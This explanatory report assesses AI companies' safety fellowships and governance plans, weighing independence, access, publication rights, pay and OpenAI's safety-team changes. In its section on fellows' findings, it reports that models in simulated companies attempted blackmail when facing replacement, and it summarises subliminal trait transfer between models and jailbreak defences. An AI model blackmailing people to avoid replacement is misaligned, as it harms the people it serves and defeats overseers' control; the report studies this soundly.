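# Corporate AI safety fellowships and governance plans: what they contain and how to judge them

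## What these programmes and plans are, and five questions to ask of them

AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build general-purpose AI models. These programs learn from very large amounts of data and can then write, code and operate other software. The companies warn that these models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could act in ways nobody intended. Much of what the companies do about these risks is private, so outsiders can judge only the public part, which is mostly safety fellowships, governance plans and outside assessment.

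A safety fellowship is a fixed-term research placement on AI safety in which a company (the host company) funds and mentors a fellow, usually without employing them. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship (OpenAI, 2026), for example, runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. It pays a monthly stipend, provides computing power and mentors, and expects each fellow to finish a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). Fellows get no access to OpenAI's internal systems. The hiring share is the proportion of former fellows who go on to work for their host company. Anthropic puts its own at over 35%.

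A governance plan is any published document in which an AI company says how it will manage the risks of its own models and who decides. The main kind is the safety framework, which ties tests for dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use or protecting it against theft. Frameworks usually set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's duties apply. For example, a framework might say that if tests show a model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company will not release it without named protections against misuse. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes the usual process as two rounds of work by internal teams, one on what the model can do and one on whether the safeguards suffice.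 So a company's own staff normally run the tests that trigger its duties. Companies publish some of the results in a system card, a report released with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

Outside assessment is the examination of a company's models or safety practices by a person or organisation that the company does not employ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" to cover both evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it, and verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. It keeps the word "audit" for a systematic, evidence-based examination. Its example of an early audit is a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. It places that review at the lowest of four levels of assurance, where the auditor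 still relies heavily on what company staff say. (Three of the paper's many authors work at METR.) An embedded assessor works inside the company for a period, with access to some internal systems and staff. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for such teams to have "employee-like access", meaning access to systems, documents and colleagues comparable to a company researcher's. No assessment yet amounts to a certificate of safety, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the science too young for that.

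These programmes and plans are recent. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such frameworks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the commitments also cover external evaluations. In late 2024 Anthropic invited applications for a six-month pilot fellowship with 10 to 15 places, and OpenAI announced its own fellowship in April 2026. Meanwhile, legislators began to make the voluntary frameworks mandatory. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish one, and New York's RAISE Act, finalised in 2026, imposes a similar requirement from January 2027. The European Union's 2025 code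 of practice asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word.

### Capacity, authority and oversight

Announcements in this field often fail to distinguish between research capacity, authority and oversight. Research capacity means the people, money and computing power devoted to safety problems. Authority means the formal power to approve, delay or stop the training, internal use or release of a model. Oversight means that an independent party can check the company and tell others what it found.

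Capacity alone can achieve a good deal. More than 200 fellows have passed through Anthropic's programme since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from it, by the company's own count. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals) after seeing only a handful of attacks, and Anthropic calls this a key component of the safeguards at one tier of its safety framework. A fellow's research can therefore change how a company guards its models. But Anthropic chose to adopt the method, and its description of the programme mentions no power for fellows to require that.

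Fellows typically have no direct authority over product releases, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, and OpenAI gave no details of how their findings would enter its product decisions. A company can also fund more outside safety research while cutting its internal safety staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* notes that OpenAI announced its fellowship hours after a *New Yorker* investigation reported that the company had dissolved two internal teams, one working on superalignment (keeping AI systems far more capable than people under control) and one on readiness for human-level AI. The timing doesn't prove anything about motive, but it does show why a new fellowship is poor evidence about who holds power inside the company.

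A fellowship can still achieve its stated aim. Anthropic said it wanted its pilot to widen the pool of safety researchers, and the programme looks successful on that measure. But a wider pool of researchers is not a check on the company that pays them.

Authority and oversight can also exist without each other. A committee of executives may have the power to block a release while nobody outside the company can learn how it reached its decisions. An outside laboratory may publish a damning report on a model that stays on sale. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can spot a model's flaws but cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools to back them.

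### The five questions

Readers can use five questions to find out what a programme or plan actually provides. "Examiner" here means a fellow, an outside assessor or anyone else whose work the company presents as scrutiny.

1. Who chooses what to examine?
2. What may the examiner see?
3. What may the examiner publish?
4. Who pays, appoints and can remove the examiner?
5. What must the company do when the examiner reports a problem?

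This list is the report's own, but it draws mostly on *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022). *Outsider Oversight* compared 13 American audit systems, from organic food labels to nursing homes, and sorted their differences under scope, independence, privileges such as access, professional standards, and action after the audit. The list splits the last heading into two questions because a company may let an examiner publish a finding and still do nothing about it. It has no question on professional standards because an outsider would have little to look up, as Brundage and colleagues are still calling for someone to set up an accreditation scheme for auditors of frontier AI (the most capable models).

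The choice of subject matters because a company can pass a narrow examination and leave its worst problem untouched. Raji and colleagues give two examples from hiring software. Pymetrics helped to frame its auditors' questions, and the audit of HireVue covered the documentation of only one of its assessments of job candidates. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, and to change the scope when they find something unexpected. UK AISI likewise treats the choice of which risks to evaluate as part of independence. In a speech reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, described the alternative: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Auditors who choose their own subject still need a specific question. Raji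 and colleagues warn that asking "Is there bias?" will produce less usable results than asking whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of housing law.

On what the examiner may see, the standard vocabulary comes from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets the examiner send inputs and read outputs.
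- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model picks its next word.
- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and allows fine-tuning, which is further training that can bring out dormant abilities.
- Outside-the-box access covers the surroundings: code, training data, documentation, the company's own test results.

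An examiner with only black-box access cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it, and a filter may be much easier to remove. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the milder argument that black-box access is the necessary minimum, that it shows how the system would behave in practice, and that the need for more depends on context. The two papers are compatible, since the other describes what that minimum misses. Charnock and colleagues add time as a separate dimension of access. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies have reason to be cautious about deep access, which could leak trade secrets or expose ways round the safeguards, but Charnock and colleagues think secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and on-site rooms can probably contain the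 risk. Stephen Casper is an author of the Charnock paper and *Frontier AI Auditing* as well as his own, so the agreement among the three is somewhat weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

Findings can fail to reach the public even without a ban on publication. Raji and colleagues recount that HireVue made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read its audit. In frontier AI, according to Brundage and colleagues, assessors generally work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and companies sometimes do not name them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes company terms that left researchers without a contract unsure whether testing a model for flaws would break the usage policy. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a full account of a biological-weapons test could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues would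 give the complete report to the company's board and a redacted one to the public. It then matters who makes the redactions and on what grounds. If an assessor learned something only informally, the company can issue an attestation, a formal statement confirming the fact, so that the assessor can publish it.

The question about pay and appointment has the best evidence, most of it from outside AI. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen both audited the energy company Enron and sold it consulting services, and feared losing a lucrative client; Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. The United States responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created a public board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Raji and colleagues also cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the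 firm under audit. Car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones, and a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that monitors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. The evidence for forcing auditors to rotate is mixed, because a new auditor also knows less about the client. Nobody has run such a trial on AI assessors, so applying these findings to them is an inference, but there is no obvious reason they would behave differently. Brundage and colleagues add that a fee that does not depend on the result is not enough protection, since the assessor may still hope for the next contract or for continued access. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees is considered a threat to the auditor's independence, but that limit will be hard to keep in AI because there are so few frontier companies.

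Voluntary schemes tend not to require companies to act on what testing finds. Companies sometimes do so anyway. Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed problems before release after tests by British and American government institutes uncovered them. But goodwill is a weak guarantee. Raji and colleagues describe how Facebook had said it was dealing with discrimination in its housing and job advertisements, and it took repeated audits to reveal that the discrimination continued. Bogen's requirements for outside testing include mandatory repair of deficiencies, channels for telling outside parties about failed checks, and clearly assigned responsibilities. In finance, the American oversight board uses a subtler incentive. It keeps certain criticisms of an audit firm unpublished if the firm remedies them within 12 months, which gives the firm a reason to act quickly.

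### An invented example

Suppose a company called Northmoor AI opens a "resident assessor" programme. The assessors choose which risks to study and may change their choice midway. They get eight weeks, a version of the model without its refusal training, and the company's internal test results. They may publish whatever they find after a 30-day check in which Northmoor can remove only details that would help an attacker. The programme passes on choice of subject, access and publication.

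Northmoor also selects the assessors, pays them, and can end their contracts without giving a reason. It says it will "consider [their findings] carefully". The programme fails the questions about how assessors are appointed and what the company is obliged to do.

In the sixth week, an assessor discovers that a simple attack breaks a safeguard against misuse. She tells Northmoor, which thanks her and releases the model on schedule a few days later. Her report appears the following month, accurate and complete, and Northmoor does not invite her back. The programme has added research capacity and some oversight, but that oversight will shrink if the next assessor holds back criticism to be invited back. It has given nobody outside Northmoor any authority over the release. To fix these problems, Northmoor could let an independent fund select and pay the assessors. It could also make a binding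 commitment that, before releasing a model, it will either repair any reported fault or explain publicly why it won't.

A score of three out of five is of little use without knowing which three questions a programme passed. Northmoor would have the same score if it had passed on appointment and duties but failed on access and publication, yet the programme would be quite different. Its assessors would be well protected, but they would see little and could tell the public nothing. Raji and colleagues suspect that the features of an audit interact in this way, and that access may matter only when the auditor is also independent. They argue that if a company picks and pays its auditor, sets the scope and the access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit may be indistinguishable in practice from one the company carries out on itself.

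## Reading a fellowship's terms: pay, mentors, access and outputs

Companies announce their fellowships in general terms and leave much of the detail to a job posting or application form. The details also change between cohorts, so it helps to compare postings from different dates.

Anthropic designed its pilot fellowship, with 10 to 15 places, for mid-career technical people who wanted to move into safety research. Fellows would work full time with Anthropic's researchers for six months from March 2025, and each would ideally finish with a paper as first or joint first author. Later cohorts last four months, with a possible extension. At the start of 2026 Anthropic was recruiting for safety and, in a sister programme, for security. By the middle of the year it had expanded the programme to five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics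 and societal impacts. A careers notice from USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school, lists the last track as the Anthropic Institute Fellows, who work on economics and policy.

Not all of these tracks are about safety. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success, and researchers call a set of such tasks an environment. Fellows on the reinforcement learning track may build environments for safety work or ones that improve Claude in their own area of expertise. Anthropic calls some of the fellows' projects "capabilities-focused". The programme's stated purpose has changed too, from "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent" in the posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts to "foster AI research and engineering talent" a few months later. An Anthropic fellow is therefore no longer necessarily a safety researcher, so it helps to check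 which track a fellow was on. Anthropic doesn't say how many of its 200 or more fellows were on each track.

For the cohort starting in January 2027, Anthropic is recruiting for machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning through a separate posting. An October 2026 copy on the job board WFH.team, *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, lists the same length and pay as before, but the shared workspace is in San Francisco instead of Berkeley and London.

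OpenAI's fellowship is a pilot, so it has no earlier terms to compare. OpenAI announced it on 6 April 2026, took applications until 3 May and promised applicants a decision by 25 July. The programme runs from 14 September to 5 February, a little under five months, though Campus Technology describes it as six months. OpenAI did not announce how many fellows it would take. As of autumn 2026, it appears to have published neither the fellows' names nor any of their work, which isn't due until February.

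### From application to project

Neither company asks for a doctorate or published papers. Anthropic wants fluent Python, full-time availability and a strong technical background, and it counts interest in a permanent job there as one sign of a good candidate. The companies differ most on immigration. Anthropic will not sponsor visas, so its fellows must have or independently obtain the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and must live in that country during the programme. OpenAI accepts people on J-1 exchange visas and on F-1 student visas with work authorisation, and considers other cases individually, according to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026). A researcher with no right to work in any of those three countries would therefore have a better chance with OpenAI.

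Anthropic has selected fellows through an application and reference check, then technical assessments and interviews, and finally a discussion of research. OpenAI's process ends with a live interview with one or more potential mentors, according to a copy of its application terms on the scholarship site Scholars World. The copy lists 16 possible mentors from the company's safety and alignment teams. Mentors therefore help choose the fellows they will supervise, much as academics choose their doctoral students. This is sensible for teaching, but it also means that the host company chooses anyone who might use the fellowship to examine it.

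Anthropic matches each accepted fellow with a mentor and a project. It says that mentors "pitch" project ideas to fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor, and that the research questions align with the company's own priorities. Choosing from projects proposed by company staff helps in a four-month placement. A newcomer with an untested idea might need half that time to learn that it doesn't work, whereas a mentor can start them on something promising. But a question that no mentor pitches will probably go unstudied.

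OpenAI lists priority areas for its fellowship, including safety evaluation, robustness, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse, but does not explain who proposes the projects. Its staff also mentor fellows at the non-profit MATS. According to MATS's description of that mentoring stream, *OpenAI Safety Team*, most fellows work on something that fits their mentor's ongoing research. The same team may well run OpenAI's own fellowship in a similar way, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

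### The role of Constellation

Anthropic and OpenAI both partner with Constellation, a non-profit that runs a research centre in Berkeley and wants advanced AI to be developed and governed safely. Its research programmes team supports both companies' fellowships and its own, Astra.

Constellation has managed applications and interviews for Anthropic's safety and security fellows, run the Berkeley workspace and supported fellows during the programme. Anthropic directly supports fellows on capabilities projects. In mid-2026 all applicants still used Constellation's portal, but Anthropic was working to separate the two groups. Constellation provides OpenAI's fellows with desks in Berkeley and runs an email address for applicants' questions, while OpenAI says it reviews the applications. Fellows in both programmes may also work remotely.

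In the acknowledgements to *Value Probes* (2026), a paper from the Anthropic programme on red teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), one of the fellows thanks Anthropic for its support and Constellation for the office space. He also mentions spending almost half a year with the other fellows, which suggests that he got an extension.

The company schemes and Constellation's own are closely linked. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists mentors from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside those from non-profits, with a note that the company mentors take part through their employers' fellowships. The autumn 2026 round of Astra had the same start date, end date and application deadline as OpenAI's fellowship, according to the funding directory Granted AI.

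Constellation is a separate organisation whose published role in the company fellowships is to provide recruitment, workspace and support. Neither company's public terms give it a say over which projects go ahead or what fellows may publish, so its involvement does not show that an independent body oversees the fellowships.

### Models, tools and the expected output

Anthropic's fellows "primarily" use external infrastructure, such as open-source models and public APIs (interfaces that let any customer's software send requests to a model). "Primarily" allows exceptions, but Anthropic does not explain who gets them. OpenAI rules out internal access but provides API credits and other resources "as appropriate".

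Fellows can do a lot with public tools. An open model can give them white-box access even if they have only black-box access to the host company's own products. Anthropic's fellows released a tool that partly traces the internal steps a model takes to reach an output, so that other researchers can do the same on supported models. Another group put 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict between goals, some from several companies behaved harmfully, including by attempting blackmail. A study like this has to rely largely on black-box access, because no host can give fellows white-box access to all its rivals' models.

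A third project examined "subliminal learning." The fellows had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. The effect persisted after rigorous filtering of the data but occurred only when both models came from the same base model. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, which matters to any company that trains one model on another's output.

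Public tools help much less with questions about the host company itself. A fellow with only API access cannot test the company's unreleased models or check whether staff respond to its internal alarms. A fellow's paper about AI models in general is weak evidence of how well the host guards its own models.

Anthropic's goal is a public output, such as a paper submitted to a conference or journal. This is looser than the pilot's aim of a first-authored paper for every fellow, and it suits projects that produce a tool. OpenAI says it is especially interested in work relevant to the wider research community but doesn't say that the output must be public.

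Anthropic does not guarantee fellows a job after the fellowship, though over a third of its former fellows have joined the company. OpenAI's announcement does not mention jobs at OpenAI.

### What a fellow costs

Anthropic pays a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. OpenAI's announcement mentions a stipend and computing support but gives no amounts. Exame and the Scholars World copy both report that OpenAI pays the same weekly stipend as Anthropic and up to $15,000 a month for computing. Both probably took the figures from OpenAI's application form, so they aren't independent confirmations.

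The calculation is short:

- At Anthropic, four months is about 17.3 weeks, so the stipend comes to about $67,000. Four months of computing adds $60,000, for a total of roughly $125,000.
- At OpenAI, 21 weeks of stipend comes to about $81,000. Computing at the reported maximum for 4.8 months adds about $72,000, for a total of roughly $150,000.

Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* likewise puts the Anthropic stipend at a little over $65,000. OpenAI's total is higher only because its programme is longer; both companies would spend nearly $32,000 per fellow per month. The OpenAI total is a maximum, and a fellow who needs half the computing budget would cost about $117,000. Anthropic's total assumes that fellows spend the whole computing budget and that nobody stays longer. Extending a placement to six months on the same terms would bring the total to about $190,000.

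These sums leave out benefits, workspace, API credits, whatever the companies pay Constellation, and the mentors' time. Mentoring may be the largest omission, since senior AI researchers are highly paid and have other work to do. On Anthropic's current terms, 200 fellows would cost about $25 million in stipends and computing. The actual cost of its past cohorts will differ because some had different terms.

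### Comparison with independently run programmes

OpenAI's stipend is high for the field, equivalent to about $200,000 a year. Under the terms Constellation published for early 2026, Astra fellows received $8,400 a month, about half as much, though they could be doing similar work in the same building as OpenAI fellows. Astra fellows doing technical research had a computing budget similar to OpenAI's.

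MATS is a useful comparison because an educational non-profit runs it. For its ten-week autumn 2026 round, MATS offered $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and a computing budget of $8,000 a month. That was double the monthly computing budget for the 12-week summer round, which was $12,000 in total.

| | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Astra Fellowship | MATS, autumn 2026 |
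|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Anthropic, with Constellation for safety and security | OpenAI, with Constellation | Constellation | MATS |
| Length | 4 months, may be extended | 21 weeks | 5 months | 10 weeks |
| Stipend | $3,850 a week | $3,850 a week (reported) | $8,400 a month | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |
| Computing, per month | About $15,000 | Up to about $15,000 (reported) | About $15,000 for technical fellows | $8,000 |
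| Stipend and computing, whole programme | About $125,000 | Up to about $150,000 | About $117,000 for technical fellows | About $30,000 |
| The same, per month | About $32,000 | Up to about $32,000 | About $23,000 | $13,000 |

A project may not be independent even if the fellowship's organiser is. MATS recruits mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as from non-profits, and a fellow in its OpenAI stream will probably work on something an OpenAI researcher was already pursuing. GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, has allowed more freedom. Its *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) says that fellows in Washington carried out a project "of their choice". Its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) instead describes a project "under expert guidance", although some summer fellows extended their own earlier work. Policy research also tends to need far less computing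 power than technical research, so a fellow depends less on a host with a large budget.

Campus Technology mentions comparable schemes at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta but gives too little detail to compare pay, access or output.

### What the public terms don't settle

The most important gap concerns publication. Anthropic sets fellows the goal of a public output, but it does not promise to let them publish whatever they find. In their public terms, neither company says who reviews a draft, how long the review may take or on what grounds the company can ask for cuts. Anthropic's publication figures don't show whether it blocks papers, since a fellow may lack one because the company objected or because an experiment failed.

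Confidentiality is just as unclear. A fellow without access to internal systems still talks regularly with people who have it, and may hear about an unreleased model or a safeguard that isn't working. Most companies would want a non-disclosure agreement to cover this, but neither company mentions one in its public terms. If there is one, a fellow may need the company's approval before publishing something learned in conversation. It is also unclear whether fellows who attack a model through its public API are exempt from the usage policy for ordinary customers.

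The companies also don't explain who owns the results. An employer usually owns what its staff produce, but Anthropic said its pilot fellows were not employees, so ownership of their work would depend largely on the agreement they signed. Ownership may matter little for a paper, but the owner of a benchmark can decide who gets the test questions and whether anyone updates them. A company might also have good reason to withhold a dataset of working jailbreaks.

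Suppose a fellow believes she has found a serious flaw in the host's model, and her mentor thinks the result is noise. She might be wrong, since newcomers often overestimate their first results, but the public terms describe no way to get a second opinion, change mentors or publish without the mentor's agreement. They also don't specify whether the company can end a fellowship early. A long dispute favors the mentor, because six weeks is more than a third of a four-month placement and the company decides whether to extend it. Constellation's staff might help settle the dispute informally, but neither company says this is part of their job.

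The private agreements may deal with all of this adequately. The companies could show that by publishing a blank copy of the contract fellows sign. Until then, an outsider can ask former fellows whether anyone at the company had to approve their paper, and whether that person asked for changes.

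## Testing whether a fellowship is independent and can change anything

OpenAI says its fellowship supports "independent safety and alignment research". Anthropic says only that its fellows investigate some of the company's own highest-priority questions. The answers to the five questions below are based on the companies' public terms.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to examine? | Mentors "pitch" ideas and fellows choose among them; projects are "aligned with our research priorities" | The company lists "priority areas"; who proposes projects is unknown |
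| What may the fellow see? | Fellows "primarily use external infrastructure"; the exceptions are unknown | Fellows "will not have internal system access" |
| What may the fellow publish? | The goal is "a public output"; any right to publish is unknown | The company expects "a substantial research output"; any right to publish is unknown |
| Who pays, appoints and can remove the fellow? | Anthropic pays and selects, with Constellation's help; grounds for removal are unknown | OpenAI pays and will "review all submissions"; grounds for removal are unknown |
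| What must the company do about a reported problem? | No public duty | No public duty |

Neither fellowship is a form of oversight, because each host company chooses and pays the people who might criticise it. Neither company has publicly promised to respond to a fellow's findings or act on them.

Lack of internal access can help a fellow stay independent in one way. A fellow who uses only open models and public APIs has little information that the host could fairly call a trade secret, and other researchers can repeat the work. If a company tried to suppress such a study, it might only delay it.

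These concerns count against OpenAI's use of the word "independent", at least until the company explains who picks the projects and who can stop a paper. They are not objections to the fellowships as research training.

### Reading the publication and hiring shares

Only Anthropic has published results so far. Its figures have changed over time, and so has what they measure.

| Where the figures appeared | Share who published | Share hired |
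|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier announcement, for the first cohort | Over 80% "produced papers" | Over 40% joined |
| Anthropic's January 2026 job posting, for "previous cohorts" | Over 80% "produced papers" | Over 40% received an offer |
| Built In, for "previous cohorts" | Not given | 25% to 50% received an offer |
| Anthropic's announcement for the January 2027 cohort | Over 65% of more than 200 fellows "have published work" | Over 35% of past cohorts joined |

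The fall in the publication share doesn't establish that the programme became less productive as it grew, though it may have. The latest share covers everyone who has taken part since early 2025, probably including people whose projects were still under way. For example, if Anthropic had 200 fellows and 130 had published, the share would be 65%. But if 50 of the 200 hadn't finished yet, the share among those who had finished would be 130 out of 150, or 87%. Papers also tend to appear some months after the research ends, which lowers the figure for recent cohorts.

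The early figures are based on few people. Anthropic planned for at most 15 fellows in its pilot. In a cohort of that size, "over 80%" means at least 13 people, and one fellow changes the result by almost seven percentage points. The measure also changed. "Produced papers" could include an unpublished draft, while "published work" could include a software tool. Neither measure shows how many papers there were, because fellows often work in pairs or larger groups.

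Anthropic's two hiring figures measure different things. In one version of its text, Anthropic said that over 40% of the first cohort joined the company. In its January 2026 posting, it said that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. Some people turn offers down, so the share who joined could be lower than the share who received offers. Both statements could still be true. If eight of 15 fellows received offers and seven accepted, 53% would have received offers and 47% would have joined. Built In gives a range for offers that is too wide to settle whether both are true.

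Unfinished projects don't explain the fall in the hiring share as easily, because Anthropic counts only past cohorts. However, the figure now includes only people who joined "to work full-time on AI safety", so it would leave out anyone hired for other work. That omission matters more now that some fellows work on capabilities.

The share of fellows hired also understates how many had a reason to please the company, since it leaves out those who wanted a job there and didn't get one. A more useful record would list, for each cohort, how many fellows started, finished, published within a year, received a job offer and accepted it. Anthropic must already have most of these numbers.

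### What fellows found, and whether their hosts minded

The best argument for the fellowships is the research they produce. Anthropic names several results, and they are more varied than publicity would require. The most awkward for the company comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), which reported that models in simulated companies attempted blackmail. In one scenario, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of trials, the same rate as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This was unflattering, but Anthropic can't have been shocked, because it had disclosed similar behaviour in the model's system card a month earlier. The study also showed that its rivals' models had the same problem.

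In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. This finding was unwelcome for developers in general because it casts doubt on a common safety measure, filtering training data for harmful content. It did not reveal a fault specific to Anthropic's products. The open-source circuit-tracing tool was not bad news for anyone. Outside researchers can also use it to test their explanations of a model's reasoning by changing the model's internal features.

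Security fellows built AI agents that found weaknesses in blockchain smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money automatically. Anthropic puts the value of those weaknesses at $4.6 million and says the agents also found two previously unknown flaws. It concludes that AI systems can now carry out profitable attacks without human help. That conclusion is uncomfortable for a company that sells such systems, but it also supports what Anthropic tells governments about the dangers of advanced AI.

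The rapid-response method, the jailbreak defence that Anthropic says it built into its safeguards, is the best evidence that a fellow can change what a company does. But Anthropic is the only public source for that claim, and it wanted this result, because a better defence against jailbreaks makes it easier to release a model. A finding that the defences didn't work might have delayed a release.

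Anthropic chose these examples, so they probably show the programme at its best. Even so, they establish that fellows can publish bad news about AI models, including Claude. None of the projects in Anthropic's announcement examines whether the company kept its safety commitments or made a sound decision to release a model.

### Jobs, agendas and influence over releases

Critics of company fellowships rightly point out that fellows have no say over releases. This is a rather weak objection to the fellowships themselves, because a newcomer on a four-month placement shouldn't be able to veto a product. It becomes a strong objection when a company cites its fellowship as evidence that somebody is checking its decisions.

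The prospect of a job is more troubling. Anthropic looks for applicants who would be interested in working there, then pairs fellows with staff whose opinions are likely to matter if they apply for a job. This could influence fellows even if they falsify nothing. They might choose a project about models in general instead of one about Claude, or describe a serious flaw as an area for future work.

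Fellows who hope to be hired by an AI company are not independent critics of it, even though there are good reasons to take the job. Former fellows who join a company can see unreleased models, raise concerns with the people building them and report misconduct that an outsider would never discover. If safety researchers refused to work at AI companies, the companies would still build the models, but with fewer employees who worry about the risks.

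Employment can also restrict what researchers publish and say. Miles Brundage, first author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until October 2024. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks.) He said he was leaving for more independence and freedom to publish, according to Rafieyan, in *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI*. Other departing employees faced stricter limits. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI made them sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company, and that barred them from acknowledging the clause existed. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he hadn't known about the provision, OpenAI had never enforced it and the company was correcting its paperwork. There is no public evidence that fellows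 have signed anything similar, but these agreements are a good reason to ask for a fellowship's contract.

The host's control over the agenda is probably the most important of these complaints, because it can't be detected by reading the papers individually. Each project can be honest and competent even when a subject is missing from the cohort's work as a whole. An outsider can list a cohort's papers and check which of the host's known problems none of them covers. A gap doesn't prove interference, since some problems can't be studied without internal access, but it shows where the fellowship provides no information.

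### OpenAI's safety teams and the 20% pledge

The final complaint is that companies use fellowships as a substitute for their own safety staff. Critics have mainly directed it at OpenAI, because of when it announced its fellowship. The *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz appeared on 6 April 2026. It reported that OpenAI had closed the two safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its American tax filings. OpenAI announced its fellowship a few hours later, at 12:12 p.m., according to The Next Web, and Farrow pointed out the coincidence on social media.

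Some of this was already public. Six weeks earlier, Gioino (2026) had reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company had removed the word "safely" from its mission. The *New Yorker* added detail. When its reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety (preventing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), an OpenAI representative replied that this was "not, like, a thing". According to Tech Brew, Altman told them that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

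OpenAI is very unlikely to have created the fellowship in response to the article, because it had already arranged mentors, dates, an application form and desks at Constellation, which takes more than a few hours. But Altman had spoken to the reporters, so the company knew an investigation was coming. It could have timed the announcement around the article, though no public document shows whether it did.

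The record of OpenAI's safety teams is more informative than the timing. OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The company said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August. In October, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team and moved the staff to other teams.

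Critics often also cite the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI closed in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team had seven employees and existed to promote OpenAI's mission. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI described it as a support function that helped staff and the public understand the company's work. It is therefore doubtful that the team was Superalignment's successor, as The Next Web calls it. Closing it may have been unwise, but it did not end a research programme on controlling advanced AI.

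More changes followed the fellowship announcement. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The *Financial Times* then reported that, at the end of the month, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told ETV Bharat that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to a new head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The two accounts may partly describe the same facts, since a company can divide a team's work among several groups and still say that the team exists.

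Reorganising a team does not necessarily reduce safety work. Google and Meta have also spread safety staff across their organisations, and companies argue that this brings safety into everyone's work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Critics reply that a dedicated team is more likely to get resources and influence over decisions. To settle the question, an outsider would need to know how many people work on safety, how much computing power they have and whether their managers can delay a product.

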